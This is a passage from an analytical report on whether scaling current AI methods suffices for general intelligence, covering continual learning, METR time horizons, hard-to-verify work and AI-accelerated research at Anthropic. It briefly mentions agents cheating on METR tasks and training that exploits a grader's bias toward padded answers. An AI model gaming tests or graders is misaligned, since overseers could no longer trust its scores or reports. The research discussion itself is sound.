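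It is hard to say how quickly data efficiency is improving, because measures such as Epoch AI's index record what models can do, not how much data they needed. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, argues that data efficiency has improved over the past decade but far too slowly to close the gap with humans in the next one. The post's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned from records of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, less than 1/2,500 of AlphaStar's total.

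The post also argues that many jobs leave too few records for models that learn so slowly. Psychotherapy sessions are private, for example, and few people film themselves using an obscure factory tool. This argument is stronger than the post's claim that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field, which the mathematical results of 2026 refute. Those results show that models that learn inefficiently can still do original work where practice problems are plentiful.

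### Learning in context and in the weights

A model that took huge amounts of data to train can still learn some new things quickly. GPT-6 Astra learned the secret ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to its weights, by using information in its context window. The context window is all the text a model can take into account at once, including instructions, documents, earlier messages and its own reasoning. Examples in that text can improve the model's next answer immediately, but the model loses the improvement once the text is no longer in the window.

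What a model learns in its weights lasts, but it requires further training, usually with many examples. People don't have such a sharp division between temporary and lasting learning. What someone notices at work on Monday can affect what they do on Tuesday, and over several years it can change how they think about the whole job.

This difference is the basis of Patel's (2025) case against an early arrival of AGI in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He says he had spent more than 100 hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast. They rewrote transcripts, picked out clips and helped with essays, and he rated them five out of ten at these tasks. He still hired people because the models didn't improve. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and became good after he rewrote some of those paragraphs, but that improvement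 didn't carry over to the next session.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and giving written advice to the next student. No notes would be good enough for a beginner to play well on the first try. He also found that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement the two of them had worked hard on, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

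Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Without progress on this kind of learning, he expected current systems to replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. Six months later, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that training models on programs such as Excel is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

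A third possibility is that varied training leaves a model with little to learn in any ordinary job. Amodei expects something like this. It is plausible for skills such as using Excel, but less so for an editor's sense of what one podcaster wants, because no training data can contain that before the job starts.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Patel thinks continual learning is hard. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that a model cannot acquire this ability by imitating people who have it.

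Byrnes imagines a transformer that learns to predict another program's moves as that program learns the Atari game Breakout. The program starts with random weights and changes them over a million steps until it plays well. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights. To imitate the whole learning process, the transformer would have to work out what a million changes would do to the other program's network while its own weights stay fixed. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do this is to run the other program's learning algorithm. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate someone who has studied category theory for a month, but can't imitate the learning that happens during that month.

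In the discussion below the post, Byrnes extends the argument by imagining a developer who removes everything about linear algebra from a model's training data and then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A student learns these over weeks, and each idea changes her brain before she meets the next. The model's weights don't change, so for every token it writes, it has to interpret the books again within a fixed number of layers. Byrnes thinks the model's own notes don't help, because they only add to the text it has to interpret.

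The post is about imitation, and Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from it that language models can't reach superintelligence. But the linear algebra argument would also apply to reinforcement learning, because a model trained that way still has fixed weights when someone uses it.

One commenter replied that a model could explain matrices to itself in words that its early layers can use immediately, then build on that explanation. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing notes that turn out to help. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this. The reply has some theoretical support, since Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps free a transformer from the limit on how many operations it can do in sequence. Byrnes accepts that a model could follow a long calculation this way, but says it could do so without understanding what the calculation means. The disagreement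 is about what training achieves in practice, and nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

A smaller test, *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has given mixed results. It gave models documents containing knowledge that was missing from their training data, such as fictional legal systems, made-up financial products and the rules of invented games (Epoch AI, *CL-bench* page). Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. But a typical task has about 17 criteria, and a model must meet all of them to solve it. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would solve only about 24% of tasks. The models may therefore have understood most of the new material but rarely got everything right.

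### Longer contexts, notes and retraining

People who expect current methods to be enough have proposed several ways to supply what Patel finds missing. Amodei has suggested that much longer context windows might work, because the model could then keep its whole working history instead of a summary. Someone who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day at work processes about five million tokens in six months. Storing that much is an engineering problem, but Byrnes would say that storing information doesn't create understanding.

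He makes the same objection to written memory. Someone from 30,000 BC who was given a database of facts about lasers could not use it to design a better laser sensor without years of study. The example is extreme, because a language model already understands lasers and much else. An agent learning how one office handles invoices needs a few new facts and habits, and notes may be enough for those.

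Frequent retraining addresses Byrnes's objection most directly because it changes the weights. The traditional obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network learned earlier. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and tested it on other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary retraining of all its weights. When they changed only a small set of weights in a memory layer, the model learned the new facts equally well and its score fell by 11%.

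*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a post by an AI researcher, argues that forgetting is no longer the main problem. Larger models forget less, and pretraining helps more as models grow. Companies already train each model in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Forgetting is one part of the gap that does shrink with scale, which counts in favour of the scaling-suffices hypothesis.

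According to the post, the remaining weakness is cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may also improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have practised a vast number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest. The author thinks notes, retrieval and regular retraining might together be enough, but that AI may instead need a learning system without the sharp boundary between context and weights.

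Retraining also has practical drawbacks. A company would need separate weights for each customer or would have to combine what its models learned from all customers. Training a model to reproduce what it learned in context adds knowledge fairly reliably but has trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use adapts better when facts change, but the model can learn errors from unreliable feedback.

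### Experiments with agents that remember

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice, once with its past experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They then calculate:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

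A system that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with experience has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and inconsistent price formats. It can look things up to 15 times per question and scores higher if it uses fewer lookups. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer lookups over time, until the tables change halfway through and some of its knowledge becomes wrong.

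The table shows the average gains for two models with different kinds of memory.

| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Notes the model writes for itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Automatic storage and retrieval (Mem0) | Not tested | 20.2% |
| The developer's own coding agent | 23.9% | 14.6% |

The agents clearly learned something from experience. They gained the most in predicting sales and mapping radio channels, and very little in playing poker, working in a codebase or analysing medical studies. Keeping the full history worked about as well as any memory system, or better. The agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that changes its weights, so their results cover only learning through context and notes.

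Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether experience helps newer models with machine-learning research. Five agents worked through series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its files and history from problem to problem, and another started fresh each time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 clearly improved on its fresh copy's final score, by 7.6 points, and the other four agents finished within a point of theirs.

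The experienced agents led early because they produced a working solution sooner or a better first one. After that, they were generally no better at searching for improvements. In a separate test, new agents received written lessons from earlier work. Lessons from unrelated problems improved the final results of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about as much as relevant ones did, so the content of the lessons may not have been what helped. Overall, agents used their experience to start faster but rarely to do better work, which fits what Patel described, though most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

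Outside feedback seems to matter for learning on the job. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), agents wrote instructions for themselves based on their work and then revised them. The instructions kept improving when a teacher gave feedback, but not when agents had only their own judgement. The instructions helped with tasks that follow a clear routine but sometimes made open-ended work worse.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is the most realistic of these tests, but also the hardest to interpret. It contains 120 jobs written by professionals, each with five assignments that build on one another. Claude Opus 5, with one chance to revise after feedback, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the jobs. But an agent that fails an assignment can't attempt the rest of that job, and the test included no comparison with a copy of the agent that started each job fresh. The low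 scores therefore show that the work is difficult, but not how much the agent learned from doing it.

### Which observations would separate the two views

People who think scaling suffices and people who think an ingredient is missing both accept that humans learn from far less data than current AI models, so this gap is weak evidence about who is right. Someone might have given it a probability of 0.9 if scaling suffices and 0.98 if an ingredient is missing (these numbers, like the others below, are invented). Observing the gap should then lower their belief that scaling suffices only slightly, from 50% to 48%.

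Whether the gap shrinks as models improve is much more informative, and the evidence so far is mixed. Forgetting has become less of a problem with scale, but the ability to benefit from experience has not clearly improved. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% from its history, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 did. Qin and colleagues found that the two strongest agents, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, performed slightly worse with experience than without it. Better models may have less left to learn on short problems, so these results are only weak evidence that current methods are missing something.

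Longer trials at real jobs would be a better test. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) goes some way towards this by having agents attempt series of 100 tasks both in order and independently. A stronger version would give an agent one job, such as editing Patel's podcast, for six months. Each month, judges who didn't know which was which would compare its work with that of a fresh copy of the same model that had only the written instructions a new employee would get. Both copies would need to be the same model, because otherwise improvements from a new release could be mistaken for learning on the job.

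If the experienced copy's lead kept growing through the sixth month in several different jobs, and larger models improved faster, that would be strong evidence that scaling suffices. The agents would have to rely on long contexts, notes or routine retraining, not on a new learning rule. Suppose this result had a 50% chance of appearing by the end of 2028 if scaling suffices and a 10% chance if an ingredient is missing. Seeing it would then raise a reader's belief that scaling suffices from 50% to 83%.

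The opposite result would be a lead that stops growing after the first few weeks in successive models, while those models keep improving at everything their developers train them to do. One such model would be weak evidence. If scaling suffices, the pattern might have a 10% chance of lasting through another hundredfold increase in training compute despite companies trying hard to fix it, compared with 60% if an ingredient is missing. If it did last, someone who had been 50% confident that scaling suffices should become 14% confident.

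## Long tasks carried out without help

In *Continual Learning Exam*, one failed assignment ends the whole job. Yann LeCun has argued that language models face the same problem on a much smaller scale, because every step they take is a chance to go wrong. If each step fails with probability *e*, the probability of completing *n* steps is:

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e*, the chance of error at each step, is 0.001, a model completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time and 10,000 steps less than 0.01% of the time. On this argument, a model that seems reliable in a short conversation would be useless for a month of unsupervised work.

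However, the formula doesn't set a maximum task length. At that error rate, a model has an even chance of completing 693 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles that number, so models can complete longer tasks as long as errors keep becoming rarer.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Like Dziri and colleagues' argument about multiplication, it is much weaker if a model can correct its mistakes. If an agent repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the chance that a step does lasting damage falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the agent completes 10,000 steps 90% of the time. This works only for errors the agent can notice. If an agent writing software has misunderstood what the customer wanted, its program may pass every test and still be wrong.

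### How METR measures long tasks

The best evidence on whether AI can complete long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given probability. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it.

METR measures the length of a task by timing people who do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. The AI agent tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. People check any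 runs in which the agent seems to have cheated.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

log odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

A higher α means a more capable agent, and the log odds of success fall by β each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives 80%.

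METR's first estimates for GPT-5, for example, were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A curve through those two points has a β of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57. On a task of 4 hours 34 minutes, GPT-5 would succeed 36% of the time.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep working. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

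### From two seconds to half a day

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Seven years later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, more than 20,000 times as long. The table uses METR's revised 2026 estimates for every model except GPT-2.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
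|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

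When METR first published the trend in March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days (just over four months) for models released since 2023. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on a larger set. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

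By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set contained 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which is why the confidence interval for its time horizon is so wide. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

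METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, although models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

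### What the 80% horizon suggests about errors

METR's data offer a way to test LeCun's formula. In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found that a very simple model explained the data fairly well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. This "constant hazard" model is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. Success declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

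success rate = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks. The model also predicts that any agent's 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon.

METR's estimates don't fit the constant-hazard model well. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, or 0.18 of its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The constant-hazard model predicts 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.32. METR's early figures for o3 were 20 and 92 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, and those for Claude Opus 4 were 20 and 80 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons across the models it tested. The confidence interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, so GPT-5's result alone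 could not refute the constant-hazard model. But the 80% horizons of all these models are shorter than it predicts.

A low ratio means that agents do worse than the model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. Perhaps an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, because the worst mistakes, such as choosing the wrong approach, come early. Ord accepted this explanation in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton analysed METR's data with a more flexible formula:

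success rate = 0.5^((task length / 50% horizon)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if *k* is less than 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, success would be 6% with a *k* of 1, 20% with 0.6 and 31% with 0.37. People would therefore succeed at very long tasks more often than AI agents with the same 50% horizon.

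Newer models had much longer horizons, but their *k* had hardly changed. A critic could reasonably take this to mean that scale makes errors rarer without giving models whatever helps people finish long tasks.

But tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we cannot tell from METR's curve whether an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. Any METR curve on which the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon could also come from agents whose risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose, for example, that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its 80% horizon would be about 20 minutes and its 50% horizon about 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The ratio is this low because the agent fails the harder tasks first, even though its risk never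 falls during any task.

METR's results suggest that a model's chance of success varies greatly between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length carried the same risk of failure, the results would be mixed on nearly all of them.

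Zhao also found that lengthening a task can make its early steps harder. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the first half, which was the same in both versions. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. LeCun's formula leaves this effect out because it gives each step the same chance of failure however long the task is.

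The ratio of the two horizons is therefore poor evidence about whether agents repair their mistakes. Studying how agents work gives more direct evidence. In its first paper, METR attributes part of the growth in horizons to agents becoming more reliable and more aware of their own progress, along with better reasoning and tool use.

Another of Ord's conclusions holds despite Zhao's criticism. Much useful work requires success 99% of the time, and Hamilton's formula gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does. Both fit the data about equally well, so nobody knows how long a task today's agents can complete 99% of the time. Measuring this directly would require hundreds of varied short tasks, almost none of them faulty.

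### How far to trust the numbers

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

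This makes some of the progress after GPT-4 less impressive than it looks on METR's chart. It can't explain the growth from one hour to about 12 hours between February 2025 and February 2026, because that growth all lies outside the range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

The human times are another weak point. METR had no usable timing for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

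In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much these uncertainties matter. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, which makes tasks that defeat many people look shorter than they are. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon changes by that factor too, so the growth rate stays the same.

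An error in task times that grew with task length would change the estimated growth rate of the horizon. ErnestScribbler, who lacked the data to check, suspects that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizon has grown faster than METR estimates. If experts guessed too high for long tasks, that growth would be overestimated.

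METR's estimates also depend on which tasks it uses. When it replaced and added tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend is steep with either set of tasks, but the figure of four months is only approximate.

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only six tasks in the original set took between two and four hours, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. METR had published descriptions of many of its tasks, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training it on similar contests. The post doesn't show that any company did so. But with so few tasks of that length, even cybersecurity training that wasn't meant to raise the horizon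 could change the result noticeably.

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the size of this difference from figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured these models, so the comparison uses horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which may account for some of the gap. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If that continues, it will weaken the case that current methods reach general intelligence more than a large gap would, because it would mean that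 gains on tidy tasks carry over only weakly to real ones.

### What each side should have expected

Someone who thinks scaling suffices should have expected the horizon to keep growing, but not at any particular rate. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably compelling arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, the best model that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours by METR's estimate at the time. The horizon had grown faster than its historical rate, but it had not jumped to eight hours.

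Of the critics' arguments, the claim that errors must compound depends most on how models do on long tasks. One sceptic predicted in an online discussion in 2025 that models would fall behind even the slower, pre-2024 trend before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. Under that trend, a doubling every seven months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 would have grown to a little over three hours a year later. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the trend.

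Other critics had little reason to expect the horizon to stop growing at this length. Benson-Tilsen thinks current methods will become very good at tasks with clear results, and METR chooses tasks of that kind. Patel complains that models don't learn a job as they do it. METR's tasks are self-contained enough for a new employee or contractor who knows nothing about the project, so they leave out much of the knowledge that Patel says models fail to acquire.

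Developers also train models heavily on programming, which is one of the main things AI companies sell. The horizon could therefore grow for years because companies keep adding programming training, even if the models lacked something essential for other work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in March 2025 the horizon had an 80% chance of keeping up with its seven-month trend until the end of 2026 if scaling suffices. Suppose also that, if an ingredient is missing, there is a one-in-four chance that errors inevitably compound, in which case the chance of this result is 10%. The remaining versions of the missing-ingredient hypothesis allow for steady gains in programming, and under them the chance is 65%. The average chance under that hypothesis is then 51%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. If the trend holds, a 50% belief that scaling suffices should rise to 61%, and the compounding-error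 versions should fall from a quarter of the missing-ingredient hypothesis to about 5%.

The smoothness of the curve is weaker evidence than it seems that current methods are enough. Like the trend in Epoch AI's index, the curve plots progress against time rather than compute, so frequent new ideas may have kept it steady. If so, it might continue to general intelligence even if the missing-ingredient hypothesis is true.

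Results from other kinds of work help more, because they show whether the growth depends on practice at programming. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The similar growth rates favour scaling somewhat. The differences in level are harder to interpret, since a field may lag because it needs an ability that models lack or because companies have spent less effort on it. On a sample of Epoch AI's own work, none of six models met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

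Much longer tasks would test Patel's view more directly. Someone who spends a month on a project learns a lot about it, and the later work usually depends on that knowledge. If models cannot learn like this, their horizons should level off between a few days and a few months, even as they get better at shorter tasks. If scaling is enough, horizons should pass through that range without a lasting slowdown.

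A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, or 14 times Opus 4.6's horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach a month in spring 2027, or in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months. To measure a horizon that long properly, METR would have to pay several experts to spend a month on each task, and some of the experts would fail.

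## Work whose success cannot be checked automatically

Understanding AI points out that METR's time-horizon test, like most AI benchmarks, uses tasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified", unlike much of the work people do. A month-long programming task would be expensive for METR to set, but a program could still score it by running tests at the end. Nobody can score the choice of a research direction that way, because years may pass before anyone knows whether it was good, and people may disagree even then.

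The best evidence for current methods comes from games, code and proofs, which all have a definite standard of success. If skill at these tasks carries over to work that requires judgement, current methods may extend to nearly all cognitive work. Otherwise, models could outdo every mathematician and still fall short of general intelligence. Amodei is confident in scaling, but he gave tasks that are hard to check as one of his few reasons for doubt.

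### Training without an answer key

Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts and a quick, easy way to judge each one. In one step of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek's program checked 512 answers. If each attempt were a research project that took one person a year, a single step would take 512 years of work. The judgments would also be unreliable, because luck can make a sensible project fail or a foolish one succeed.

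A model can judge the work instead. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. But training also reinforces answers that the grader overrates. If the grader scores confident padding too highly, padded answers get above-average rewards and become more common. In 2022 Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect, using a large model in place of human judges and training smaller graders to imitate it. As they optimised answers to score well with a small grader, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose for a while and then fell.

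Rubrics make grading easier by replacing one broad question with several specific ones. Doctors can list what good medical advice would contain in a particular case, and a model can check an answer against each item. OpenAI collected 48,562 such criteria from 262 doctors for a test called HealthBench. A model is less likely to go wrong on "Does the answer tell the patient to call an ambulance?" than on "Is this good advice?" But a rubric gives credit only for what its writer thought of, so it is a poor way to judge a research idea that is valuable because it is new.

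The third possibility is transfer. A developer trains a model on problems with checkable answers and hopes that the habits it learns, such as noticing mistakes or dropping an approach that isn't working, will help with other work. Transfer bears most directly on whether current methods are enough for general intelligence, because a model whose judgement improves this way has learned something general. If judgement improves only in fields where companies have paid experts to write rubrics, developers might still cover one profession after another, but that would be weaker evidence that models can learn unfamiliar work. Outsiders seldom know which of these methods produced an improvement.

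### METR's tests of judgement

For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that need judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. These researchers design evaluations for a living, so they are well placed to tell a useful design from one that only looks professional. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

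METR's descriptions of the models' performance sound more encouraging. METR judged models a year earlier to be "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 to be "borderline above the bar". These findings are compatible if a design can be competent without measuring anything METR wants to know. The labels show improvement but are too coarse to show how far a borderline design is from a good researcher's work.

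In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such results are hard to interpret because philosophy has no answer key. If a test treats agreement with human experts as success, a model with sound but unusual opinions will score lower. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Freelance projects judged by people

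The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test whether AI agents can do paid freelance work in fields such as software, design, architecture and data analysis. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of professional work and $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same brief. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

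United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that Manus, the best agent at launch, scored 2.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1%, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

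| System | Result published | Automation rate | Approximate projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude Cowork | First half of 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, chance could move a score near 41% by about six points either way, so the rise is far too large to be due to chance. Some of the rise comes from better harnesses, which the Center for AI Safety introduced in July along with the newer models.

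Opus 4.6's results on these projects can be roughly compared with its results on METR's tasks, where its 50% time horizon was about 12 hours. If that skill had carried over fully, it should have succeeded on about half of the projects, but it succeeded on 4%. Even if its horizon was 5.3 hours, the low end of METR's confidence interval, its expected success rate on an 11.5-hour project would be about 35%, assuming that its success fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's. Matching a professional is a stricter standard than passing a set of tests, which explains some of the difference. But Fable 5.2 succeeded on nearly half of the projects nine months after Opus 4.6's release. By this measure, performance on work that people judge was less than a year behind performance on work that programs check.

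The index tests only some kinds of judgement. An architect's client, for example, has already decided what to build and written a brief, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether the project is a good idea. Freelance work is also obvious training material for AI companies, so part of the rise may come from practice on similar projects.

### AI research at Anthropic

Improving AI is a much larger open-ended task. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up this work. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR's researchers interview its staff, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

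*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

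The main public evidence is an internal version of Epoch AI's index, on which recent progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) suggests that the graph may instead show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If so, part of the apparent speedup came from a one-time increase in model size.

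Readers can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic's own estimates were at least close to METR's. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's public August report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

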